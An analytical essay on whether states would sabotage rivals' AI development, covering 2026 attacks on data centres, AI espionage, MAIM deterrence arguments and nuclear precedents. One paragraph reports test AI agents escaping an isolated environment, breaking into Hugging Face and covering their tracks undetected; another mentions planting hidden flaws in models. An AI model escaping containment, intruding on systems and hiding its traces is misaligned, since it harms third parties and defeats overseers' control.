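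Iran also threatened a much more important AI site, the $30 billion Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. In April a senior Guards officer released a video threatening its "complete and utter annihilation", according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) argues that the threat was more than rhetoric, since the Guards had already attacked commercial data centres. This is about as close as any state has come to the open threats that MAIM predicts. But Iran said it would strike if the United States attacked its power plants, as Tarre (2026) reports in *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus*. In MAIM, a state would threaten to strike unless the AI project stopped, whereas Iran's threat did not depend on what AI OpenAI trained at Stargate.

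The timing also suggests that AI progress did not trigger the attacks, since Iran struck the day after the war began. Its targets included refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions as well as data centres. AI's growing importance may still have influenced its choices. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report, says that Iran can do serious economic damage cheaply by hitting data centres because the Gulf states and the United States have invested so much in AI. In the same report, Helima Croft of RBC Capital Markets says that the attacks undermine confidence in the region as a place for AI investment. So Iran may well have wanted to hurt the Gulf's AI industry, just as it wanted to hurt its oil industry. But a state that attacked data centres to raise the cost of a war would not necessarily do so in peacetime to stop a rival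 from getting ahead.

### Two more wartime cases

The United States may have hit an AI facility too. Early on April 6 an air strike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology, a leading Iranian university in Tehran. According to Iranian media cited in News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026), the centre supported the country's AI platform and thousands of other digital services. In Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026), the university's president, Massoud Tajrishy, says the centre had spent two years training Persian-language models and served hundreds of companies. He believes the attackers destroyed it because they did not want Iran to master AI.

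If he is right, this would be the first publicly known air strike meant to stop a country from developing AI. But in an open letter about the attack, Sharif University of Technology (2026) described the loss of servers and decades of research data without mentioning AI. It also said that American and Israeli strikes had hit more than 30 educational institutions in five weeks, so the university may not have been singled out. The United States, the European Union and Britain had imposed sanctions on Sharif over alleged links to Iran's military and nuclear programmes, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026). The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) notes that Israel had said it would attack what it described as military infrastructure inside Iranian universities. The alleged military and nuclear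 links would be enough to explain the strike. Iran was also far from leading the world in AI, so even a deliberate attack on its models would reveal little about how Washington would treat China's.

Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centres. On September 23 a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. According to *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), only about one in 20 of its customers lost service, because it had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, interrupting its services and damaging its AI infrastructure. One of them was in Vladimir, east of Moscow, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s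 Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the drone attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres.

The risk of retaliation in kind gives the United States and China a reason to be cautious, since both have enormous data centres that would be hard to hide or defend. The wars of 2026 have made attacks on data centres seem more normal, but all of those attacks took place between countries already bombing each other.

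### Chinese access to American infrastructure

In February 2024 American cybersecurity agencies, the FBI and several allies warned that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some cases it had been inside for at least five years. The hackers mostly used the networks' own administrative tools, which made them hard to notice, and much of what they looked at had little value for espionage. The agencies concluded that the hackers were gaining access in advance so that China could disrupt these services in a major crisis or war.

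China publicly denies this. However, The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. The Americans present took the remarks as a warning about Taiwan, according to the Journal. If they were right, Volt Typhoon is part of China's preparation for a war over Taiwan and has no particular connection to AI.

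The same access could still be used against AI. Data centres need electricity and often water, and the systems that control their cooling are also possible targets. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, gives the example of attackers who got into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026 and raised the temperature until the shops had to throw food away. A similar attack on a data centre's cooling could force the owner to shut the centre down. The guide also warns that attackers might gain access through foreign investors and suppliers.

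China makes similar accusations. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had hacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, and had tried to plant tools that could disable its systems. Banks, power grids and communications networks depend on accurate time. The United States did not confirm the accusation, and outsiders cannot check it. But the United States probably does plant such tools in other countries' networks. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had put potentially disruptive malware inside Russia's power grid.

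Pre-positioning appears to be fairly normal between great powers, which can keep the access for years without using it. China's pre-positioning shows that it has some ability to disrupt American AI, at least through the services that data centres depend on, but is weak evidence of whether it intends to.

### Stolen secrets and disputed accusations

There is better evidence of AI espionage. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The theft damaged none of Google's machines. Economic espionage means stealing secrets with the intention or knowledge that this will benefit a foreign government, so the verdict does not establish that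 Beijing told him to do it.

The scandal at Nvidia also seems to be about acquiring American technology. US intelligence is said to show that a woman at its centre was in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until this autumn, according to a New York Times report summarised in ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. California's attorney general is investigating whether China obtained Nvidia's advanced chips or confidential information. (The company's board has since reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, after President Trump argued for his return.)

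The best-known attack on a Chinese AI developer came in January 2025. On January 27, as its app was becoming popular worldwide, DeepSeek limited new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". The Chinese security company QiAnXin reported that attackers had flooded the service with traffic and were using two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) by January 30. A QiAnXin expert told Chinese state media that some of the attacks came from internet addresses in the United States.

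This is the only incident in which someone certainly disrupted a leading Chinese developer's service, but there is little reason to think that Washington did it. An internet address shows only where a hijacked device is, and the person controlling it may be in another country. The operators of one of the botnets, RapperBot, sold attacks, and in August 2025 American prosecutors charged a man from Oregon with running it. The attacks also did little lasting harm. Existing users could still log in, and a flood of traffic to a public website would not normally affect a training run on separate machines.

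In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips, including ways to locate the chips and shut them down remotely. A remote shutdown would let Washington disable Chinese data centres without hacking into them. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. Beijing published no technical evidence, but its worry had some basis, because the American congressman Bill Foster had said in May that he wanted chips to stop working if their owner lacked the proper licence.

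In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in shipments of servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. They helped investigators build smuggling cases and did not interfere with how the servers' chips worked. The tracking was covert and served a policy of slowing China's AI, but it was law enforcement, and it put at risk only chips that the buyer had no right to have.

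Some supporters of the American data-centre boom also suspect foreign governments of backing local campaigns against it. Such campaigns can cause delays. DCD reported in September 2026 that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, had voted to pause new applications. But residents have their own reasons to object, including electricity prices and noise, so their opposition is not evidence of foreign money. If a foreign government did pay for a campaign, local officials would still decide whether to stop the project, so this would be political interference and a much less direct way of slowing AI than damaging a data centre. According to ASPI, Australia's security service has a different worry, that a foreign state might become the hidden owner of a data centre.

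### Finding out who did it

In November 2026, a series of outages affected American airlines, banks, Microsoft services and an internal network at the NSA. Senior officials told Congress they had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any connection between the outages, according to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). The NSA's outage came after the agency patched serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Rushed repairs seem the most likely explanation for at least some of the other outages, although a government might also deny a successful attack in order to hide it.

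AI systems have made it harder to work out who is responsible for an attack. In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AND Magazine's *Part 2* notes that no government or criminal gang directed them, and that OpenAI did not detect the activity until six days after it ended. Many of the agents tried to cover their tracks. If they had broken into a Chinese developer instead, Beijing would have seen a skilled and well-hidden attack from the computers of a leading American AI company, and might reasonably have concluded that Washington was behind it. Beijing would have had to decide how to respond before OpenAI knew what had happened.

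A news search for November 2026 found no report of the United States or China sabotaging the other's AI, but it returned only ten results, so it is weak evidence that none occurred.

### Why a spy may prefer to watch

A spy service that has gained access to a rival's AI developer can keep reading its files or use the access to break something, but it usually cannot do both for long. When a training run fails or a cooling system shuts down without explanation, the developer investigates and may find the intruder's tools. It can then remove them and warn other companies, so the spy service may lose access elsewhere too. American military planners call this choice an intelligence gain/loss decision, because they must weigh the effect of an attack against the information they would lose.

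Intruders can keep access to a network for years if they don't disrupt it. ASPI reports that intruders collected information from Bulgaria's state networks for five years before the authorities found them in 2026. The authorities might have found them within days if they had started shutting the networks down.

Information gained by spying is unusually valuable in AI. A developer that is behind can save months of work by copying a rival's methods, and even more by stealing a finished model. China still trails the United States by several months, so it may gain more from spying on American laboratories than from sabotaging them. A government can also use spying to learn how close its rival is to something dangerous. If it lost its access by sabotaging a training run, it might not know whether the sabotage had worked or what the developer did next.

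Sabotage would not always end a saboteur's access, since corrupted training data might go unnoticed. Access can also be lost without being used, because companies replace hardware and fix flaws, and AI tools now help them find those flaws faster. An intelligence service that expects to lose its access next month gives up less by using it today.

The calculation would also change if a government thought its rival was about to pull permanently ahead. Years of future intelligence would then be worth little, because it might arrive too late to be useful.

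## Theories of when a state would attack a rival's AI projects

Fear of falling permanently behind is one of the oldest explanations for war. Suppose two states are about equally strong today, but one will be far stronger in five years. The rising state wants to avoid a war now, so it promises to treat its rival well later. The promise may be sincere, but once the state is far stronger, nothing will force it to keep its word, and it may have new leaders by then. Its rival can foresee this and may decide to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

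A commitment problem, in political science, can cause a war even when both sides would be better off with a deal, because nothing would stop the stronger state from breaking the deal later. *Against racing to AGI* applies this idea to AI and argues that preventive war is particularly plausible if the leading state will not, or cannot, credibly promise not to dominate the others.

Delaney considers how the United States could make such a promise believable. It might train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same restriction. Washington may not want to limit itself that much, and Beijing would need some way to verify the restriction. Delaney adds that a state able to defeat all its rivals might still harm itself by doing so. The United States could have a decisive strategic advantage over China and leave it alone,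 because it wanted to keep trading or to avoid a small risk of losing a few cities. But Chinese leaders would be relying on that restraint for their country's future.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a US race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. If both are true, a race also makes war between great powers more likely, because the state that was behind would have good reason to stop the leader.

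### A simple test

A government thinking about an attack has to weigh the danger it faces against the danger of acting. It should attack only if

p × r × D > c

where p is the chance that the rival will come to dominate it if it does nothing, r is the share of that risk that an attack would remove, D is how bad domination would be, and c is the expected cost of retaliation, including any wider war.

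In an example with invented numbers, D is 100 and c is 10. If a government sees a 5% chance of domination and thinks an attack would remove 30% of that risk, the attack is worth 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5. That is well below 10, so the government should wait. If the chance of domination rises to 60% and an attack would remove half of it, the attack is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30, so the government should attack.

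Whether a government should attack depends just as much on the expected harm from attacking. If a nuclear war would be as bad as domination, an expected harm of 10 is equivalent to a 10% chance of nuclear war. An attack with a 40% chance of starting one would have an expected harm of 40, and the government should hold back even though it thinks it will probably be dominated.

The attacker's expected losses also depend on the kind of attack. Suppose a state has a 30% chance of being dominated by its rival and counts that outcome as a loss of 100. A small cyberattack might remove only 5% of the risk, which is worth 1.5, but it would pass the test if the attacker could plausibly deny it and so expected to lose only 1. A missile strike that removed half the risk would be worth 15, and would fail if the attacker expected to lose 40. With these figures, quiet sabotage passes the test at a much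 lower risk of domination than a missile strike does.

It leaves out the option of attacking later. A government that could strike just as effectively next year gains something by waiting, because it may learn that the danger was exaggerated. The pressure to attack now comes from the fear that an attack won't work later. In a reply to Delaney, one reader calculates that if developers keep getting about three times more efficient each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years. A run that small would be easy to hide. A government that expected this might attack early, or it might give up on sabotage and put its effort into its own AI.

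### When the risk is highest

Burdette and Demelash work through similar considerations in more detail. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, his newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables they use:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power a state expects
- how well the different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether the state thinks that conflict with its rival is inevitable, either because there will be a war or because the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger

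Whether a state would attack a rival's AI projects also depends on whether it expects the rival to use a lead in AI to subjugate it. Britain is far behind the United States in AI, but it has no reason to sabotage American data centres because it does not expect Washington to do this. China is much less sure that Washington wouldn't.

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to build AGI to stay ahead. The leaders must also believe that force would work and would not start a general war that could destroy their country anyway. A government would have to hold all these beliefs at once, which is probably why Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely overall.

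If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that people who convince governments that AGI will transform the world may make an attack more likely.

A government's behavior is harder to predict when it is unsure. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge. The second effect seems stronger for a missile strike, because its downsides are immediate and certain while its benefits are speculative. Uncertainty gives leaders less reason to hold back from a deniable cyberattack.

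Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks less worthwhile by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. MAIM's defenders, however, want states to avoid drastic hardening. Under the test, both positions could be partly right. Strong defences reduce r, so they discourage attacks once built. But they take years to build, and a rival that sees them going up may decide that it has to attack before they are finished. It may also take them as a sign that the builder plans to dominate it, which raises p. Hardening is probably safest if it starts early, when nobody is close to superintelligence and a rival has little reason to panic.

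### Would losing the race be fatal?

The case for attacking is weaker if a state could lose the AI race and still be secure. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, contains differing views on how much AGI would change. In his chapter, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the fear of nuclear retaliation.

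Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the US population. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads, but it cannot safely invade, because North Korea might get a few of its own through. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers, it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. By this reasoning, even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

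AGI would change this only if it made possible either a strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The rival could also add decoys. A nearly perfect defence looks even harder. Missiles can change course at random, which no amount of intelligence would let a defender predict, and a determined state could smuggle in a bomb the way criminals smuggle drugs.

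Fearon also objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything physics permits. If that were true, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy AGI projects everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

Fearon argues convincingly that nuclear weapons deter invasion, but a state can lose a great deal without being invaded. He warns that AGI might enable subversion on a mass scale, and nuclear weapons would do little to reassure a government that fears losing power at home. They also offer no protection if the rival loses control of its AI. Fearon accepts that AGI might somewhat improve a first strike's chances of success, in which case the threatened state would probably take countermeasures that are themselves dangerous. He thinks a nuclear first strike is more likely to come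 from mutual fear in a crisis than from a plan.

Karl Mueller's chapter in the same collection separates what AGI can do from what decision-makers believe it can do. Even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, a government that thinks its rival will soon be capable of one might attack. So p and D in the test are the government's beliefs, which can be badly wrong. Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into protecting the target, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the potential attacker. In the test, these reduce r, raise c and lower p, respectively. He notes that it is hard to credibly threaten retaliation for a limited or deniable attack, which is another reason covert sabotage is the most likely kind of attack.

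Sarah Kreps differs from Burdette and Demelash on timing. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states have to guess at each other's capabilities, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. That depends heavily on transparency, since a fast race in secret would give both governments less time to correct a mistake.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that in conventional war, too, the advantage of getting AGI first may be smaller than people expect. Armies adapt to what their enemies do, so even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories. Leaders who agreed would have less reason to attack a rival's AI projects.

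### Red lines

MAIM's critics mostly accept that states would fear a rival's superintelligence, but doubt that threats of sabotage would do much to stop the rival from building it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM has trouble meeting most of them. A rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rival must believe that the threatening state has both the ability and the will to respond. The response must harm the rival more than crossing the line would benefit it, and the rival must weigh such harms and benefits when deciding what to do.

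Hendrycks and Khoja reply to several critics that comparisons with nuclear deterrence are unhelpful, because MAIM works differently and nuclear deterrence itself has survived even though some of its assumptions are strained. This is a fair reply to critics who faulted MAIM for not resembling nuclear deterrence, but it does not answer Abecassis, whose seven conditions come from the general theory of deterrence and would also apply to a threat of trade sanctions.

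The argument over red lines is the most developed. Wildeford and Delaney say that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, because a developer can add chips and automate its research gradually, without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line does not need to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Governments can also clarify their red lines through talks or small attacks.

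Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is partly convincing. They are right that critics asked for too much precision, and vague threats can make a developer cautious. But everyone notices a blackout, so both governments know that a response is due. Research becomes automated gradually, so a rival could keep putting off its response until it was too late. Their example also counts against them, because Wildeford and Delaney argue that the same American policy, set out in the 2018 nuclear posture review, might deter China from launching a cyberattack on an American AI project.

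Abecassis also objects that an intelligence recursion might run too fast for anyone to notice and respond, which would make it useless as a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Neither side can prove its forecast. Abecassis's other objection is that the argument is circular. A state needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but under MAIM it is supposed to win those inspections by threatening to respond if the rival crosses it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual threats would gradually push states towards openness. They don't explain how the first threat would work without that openness, so this objection stands. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at things a foreign government can count, such as chip factories or large concentrations of computing power.

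### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments would miss important signs of a rival's progress. They can track chips, data centres and total computing power, but new algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 partly for this reason. Research also takes place in many laboratories at once, and a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent who checks on a rival's progress can steal its methods.

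A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. It could also fail to notice a real bid. Arnold thinks the fear of missing one could push both sides towards striking first.

Suppose, using the test's invented numbers, that a government cannot tell whether a rival's project is harmless or dangerous. An attack would gain it 1.5 if the project is harmless and 30 if it is dangerous, before subtracting the 10 it would lose either way. Attacking becomes worthwhile on average once the government thinks the chance of danger is about 30%, so it could rationally attack a project that it believed was probably harmless. The option to wait for better information would raise that threshold, but only if waiting seemed safe.

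Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspections and talks would help. This is a good defence of the proposals, but it gives much less support to the prediction that MAIM will deter states, because a leading state that thinks its work will go undetected has less reason to hold back.

### Delay and deterrence

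Even a well-timed attack might not achieve much. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Abecassis adds that developers monitor a model closely as it trains, so they might notice interference long before training finished. Sabotage may also damage only some of the hardware. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected.

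Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state threatened with sabotage has little to gain by giving in. It would lose its AI programme if it gave in, just as it would if it defied the threat and suffered the attack.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, that continuing its project costs 5, and that sabotage will stop the project with probability s. Stopping voluntarily is worth 0. Continuing is worth (1 − s) × 100 − 5, which is positive only if s is below 95%. The threat of sabotage would therefore deter a state that valued superintelligence this highly only if the sabotage were almost certain to work.

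In one of their two replies, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is useful even if the rival carries on, because the rival must spend money and time on protection. This is true, but a rich state might well accept the expense and delay rather than stop developing AI.

Their better reply is that states can push a rival towards safer methods by reserving their threats for the riskiest ones, such as a recursion. A developer that can get most of what it wants by a slower route gives up much less by avoiding the recursion, so a weaker threat might persuade it. This would not stop a state determined to dominate the others. To deter that state, its rivals would have to threaten something besides the AI project, which means moving from denial to punishment, an escalation that brings them closer to war.

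Sabotage might also work without delaying a rival's AI development. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or just claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust the model with military work, which is where a decisive advantage would have to come from.

### Escalation

Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, argues in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat of an open attack is not credible. If both sides prepared to strike anyway, they would watch each other's research with near paranoia, and a misreading could start a war. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could win by striking first. MAIM would require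 both sides to stay ready to strike first.

The claim about hundreds of targets is too strong if the aim is to stop one training run, which might depend on a handful of sites, but more persuasive if the aim is to keep a country from developing superintelligence for years. But a Chinese strike on even one American site would be extremely dangerous. Delaney notes that China apparently cannot use its long-range missiles in a way that would assure the United States they were not nuclear. American commanders would have minutes to decide whether a missile aimed at a data centre in Texas was the start of a nuclear war.

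Rehman and his co-authors also call threats to sabotage AI development unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that stopping it is self-defence. They may be right about who is to blame, but that does not make retaliation any less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to change as governments grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But norms about nuclear weapons changed after governments had seen what two bombs could do, and they may not see a comparable demonstration of superintelligence before it is too late to act.

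These theories are more convincing about less escalatory forms of attack. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare to disrupt their rivals' technology, and they don't need a theory of superintelligence to justify it. China's Volt Typhoon intrusions fit this description, but political leaders would probably decide whether to use such access, and they have many other things to lose.

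Mazarr doubts that those leaders will ever face a clear moment of decision. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and to take years to produce new weapons and goods. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a recursion could turn a gap of a few months into an enormous one. This disagreement matters most for predicting sabotage, because almost everything else in the argument depends on how suddenly one state could pull ahead. Together, the replies make a good case that states would try low-level sabotage if they expected a sudden jump, but they don't show that the threat of sabotage would keep both sides from racing.

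### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's three probabilities put rough figures on these disagreements. Each one takes the previous step for granted.

| Step | What it takes for granted | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power | The United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months | China expects to lose nearly all its power | 60% | 42% |
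| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | China has that expectation and its attacks cause that delay | 60% | 25% |

Delaney counts China as having lost nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. His 70% is a forecast of what Chinese leaders will come to believe as AI improves. Beijing's willingness to leave hundreds of thousands of H200 chips in Hong Kong suggests that they do not believe it yet. One reader replied that 70% is much too high. The reader argues that the people who matter are ageing party officials who will find the idea outlandish, and that Chinese technology executives will always be able to assure them that China is only slightly behind.

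The 60% for the second step combines two things, whether China attacks and whether the attacks work. An attempt is therefore more likely than the figure suggests. Suppose that a fearful China would attack in 80% of cases, and that three-quarters of those attacks would cause a six-month delay. Multiplying the two gives Delaney's 60%. But the chance of an attempt would then be 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, compared with 42% for a successful delay and 25% for a delay that also makes Washington back down. (The split between 80% and three-quarters is invented, since Delaney gives only the combined figure.)

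China might also attack for reasons other than fear for its survival, which would further raise the chance of an attempt. It might want to keep pace with the United States, or the two countries might already be fighting over Taiwan, in which case Delaney thinks attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish.

The likelihood of an attack also depends heavily on its kind. Another reader gives a 95% chance that a worried China would use lower-level measures such as cyberattacks, but only a 20% chance that it would launch direct strikes. The same reader argues that if low-level sabotage became routine, Washington could respond in kind, and its hawks would find it harder to argue for anything more dangerous. These are one anonymous commenter's guesses, but lower-level measures are probably more likely than direct strikes.

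Delaney multiplies the three figures on the assumption that the steps are largely independent. He does not need this assumption, because multiplying is correct as long as each figure is conditional on the steps before it. But the figures are hard to estimate separately. China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation, so anyone who lowers the third figure should probably lower the second as well. The total is also sensitive to the estimates, and would be 39% if all three were ten percentage points higher and 15% if they were ten points lower.

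The 25% estimate may understate MAIM's influence, because it counts only cases in which attacks cause a delay. If Washington foresaw the attacks, it might decide not to race, or at least not visibly. As a forecast, 25% may be too high, because it starts from the assumption that the United States develops superintelligence alone. If China stays close behind throughout, the later steps in the estimate don't follow.

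### Leaders, laggards and copying

Delaney makes China the attacker because it is behind. Under the test, the laggard usually has more motive to attack because it is the one at risk of domination. The leader expects to win anyway, so an attack would remove little risk for it, and it has more AI infrastructure to lose if the rival retaliates in kind. The laggard also gives up less if nobody builds superintelligence, because it was unlikely to build it first.

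A state with no hope of competing has the strongest motive to attack. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China does. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

Burdette and Demelash's revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, seems to contradict this. It finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, which would make the leader the more likely attacker.

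The two views are compatible if they describe different periods. Before any state has AGI, the laggard has more to fear, but it would have to attack a stronger state over a danger that may not be real. Once one state has AGI, its leaders know what the technology can do and have a monopoly to protect. They may also be better able to attack. Delaney notes that a state with a large enough lead could use its AI to interfere with its rivals' development. They might worry less about retaliation too, although Fearon's argument gives them reason to still fear nuclear weapons. On this reading, China has more motive for sabotage today, but the United States might become the greater danger after an American breakthrough, particularly if China were only months from matching it.

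A lagging state can also copy its rival's technology instead of attacking, an option the leader lacks. According to Lawfare's critique of the race metaphor, digital technologies are relatively easy to copy or reverse-engineer, so a temporary lead brings only small rewards. Wildeford and Delaney say that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM who commented on their article called such theft a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states, but it counts as espionage under the definitions used here.

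Copying lowers p at little cost. Suppose a laggard faces a 60% chance of domination, and theft would reduce this to 15%. With the earlier numbers, an attack that halved the risk would be worth 30 before the theft but only 7.5 after it, which is less than the attack's cost of 10. The laggard should therefore steal rather than attack the data centres.

Theft helps the laggard only while its spies can get in and the models they steal are still useful when they arrive. While AI is rapidly improving itself, a stolen model might be obsolete within weeks. The laggard also needs enough chips to run the model and improve it, and Delaney points out that China's shortage of computing power could keep it behind even if it had the same models as the United States. Finally, the laggard must be more worried about American power than about AI escaping human control, because stealing a dangerous system creates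 a second place where someone could lose control of it.

Washington can change the first and third of these conditions. Better security at American laboratories would make theft harder, and tighter export controls would make stolen models less useful. Both measures would help the United States stay ahead. But if they succeeded while Chinese leaders were becoming seriously afraid of American AI, they would leave Beijing with fewer alternatives to sabotage.

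## How states have treated rivals' weapons programmes

Nuclear history is the closest thing to a test of these theories. Since the 1940s, governments have repeatedly watched a rival work towards a weapon that could change the balance of power, and have usually had years to decide whether to stop it. Some attacked, but many more considered it and decided against it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

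A nuclear weapons programme belongs to a state and has one main purpose, while the leading American AI developers are private companies whose products millions of people use at work. Attacking these companies would therefore also harm the economy. Nuclear programmes depend on a few specialised plants that enrich uranium or make plutonium, and losing one can delay the rest of the programme. AI developers can replace their chips and buildings more easily because they use much the same ones as the rest of the computing industry.

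A government that steals a bomb design still needs years to produce the uranium or plutonium, whereas a stolen AI model will run on any large enough set of chips. Barnett and Scher point out that a stand-off based on threats of sabotage needs security strong enough to keep models away from non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to watch and interfere, a combination no nuclear power ever had to maintain.

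A nuclear test shows other countries that a state has built a working weapon, and AI has no agreed equivalent. In the best-known nuclear cases, the attacker already had the weapon it was trying to keep from its rival. Neither the United States nor China has superintelligence, so neither can be sure what an attack would prevent.

Most of these differences make AI a less attractive target than a bomb programme. Governments have often spared rivals who were plainly building nuclear weapons, so they would probably be at least as cautious about a rival's AI companies. The main exception is that networked data centres are exposed to cyber sabotage, which is far easier to attempt than a commando raid on a plant in the Chinese interior would have been.

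### Which programmes states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) was the first large statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They included wartime attacks, but counted an attack only if a government authorised it and meant it to delay the other country's bomb.

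A state was more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or to consider attacking it, if the two had a history of violent conflict, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign-policy interests diverged. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to hold attackers back. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude states will accept substantial harm to themselves if they believe a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

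In the version Fuhrmann and Kreps published in 2010, the coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845 (standard error 1.006). An effect that large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005), but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. Another team reproduced the figure in 2020 from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified each case correctly.

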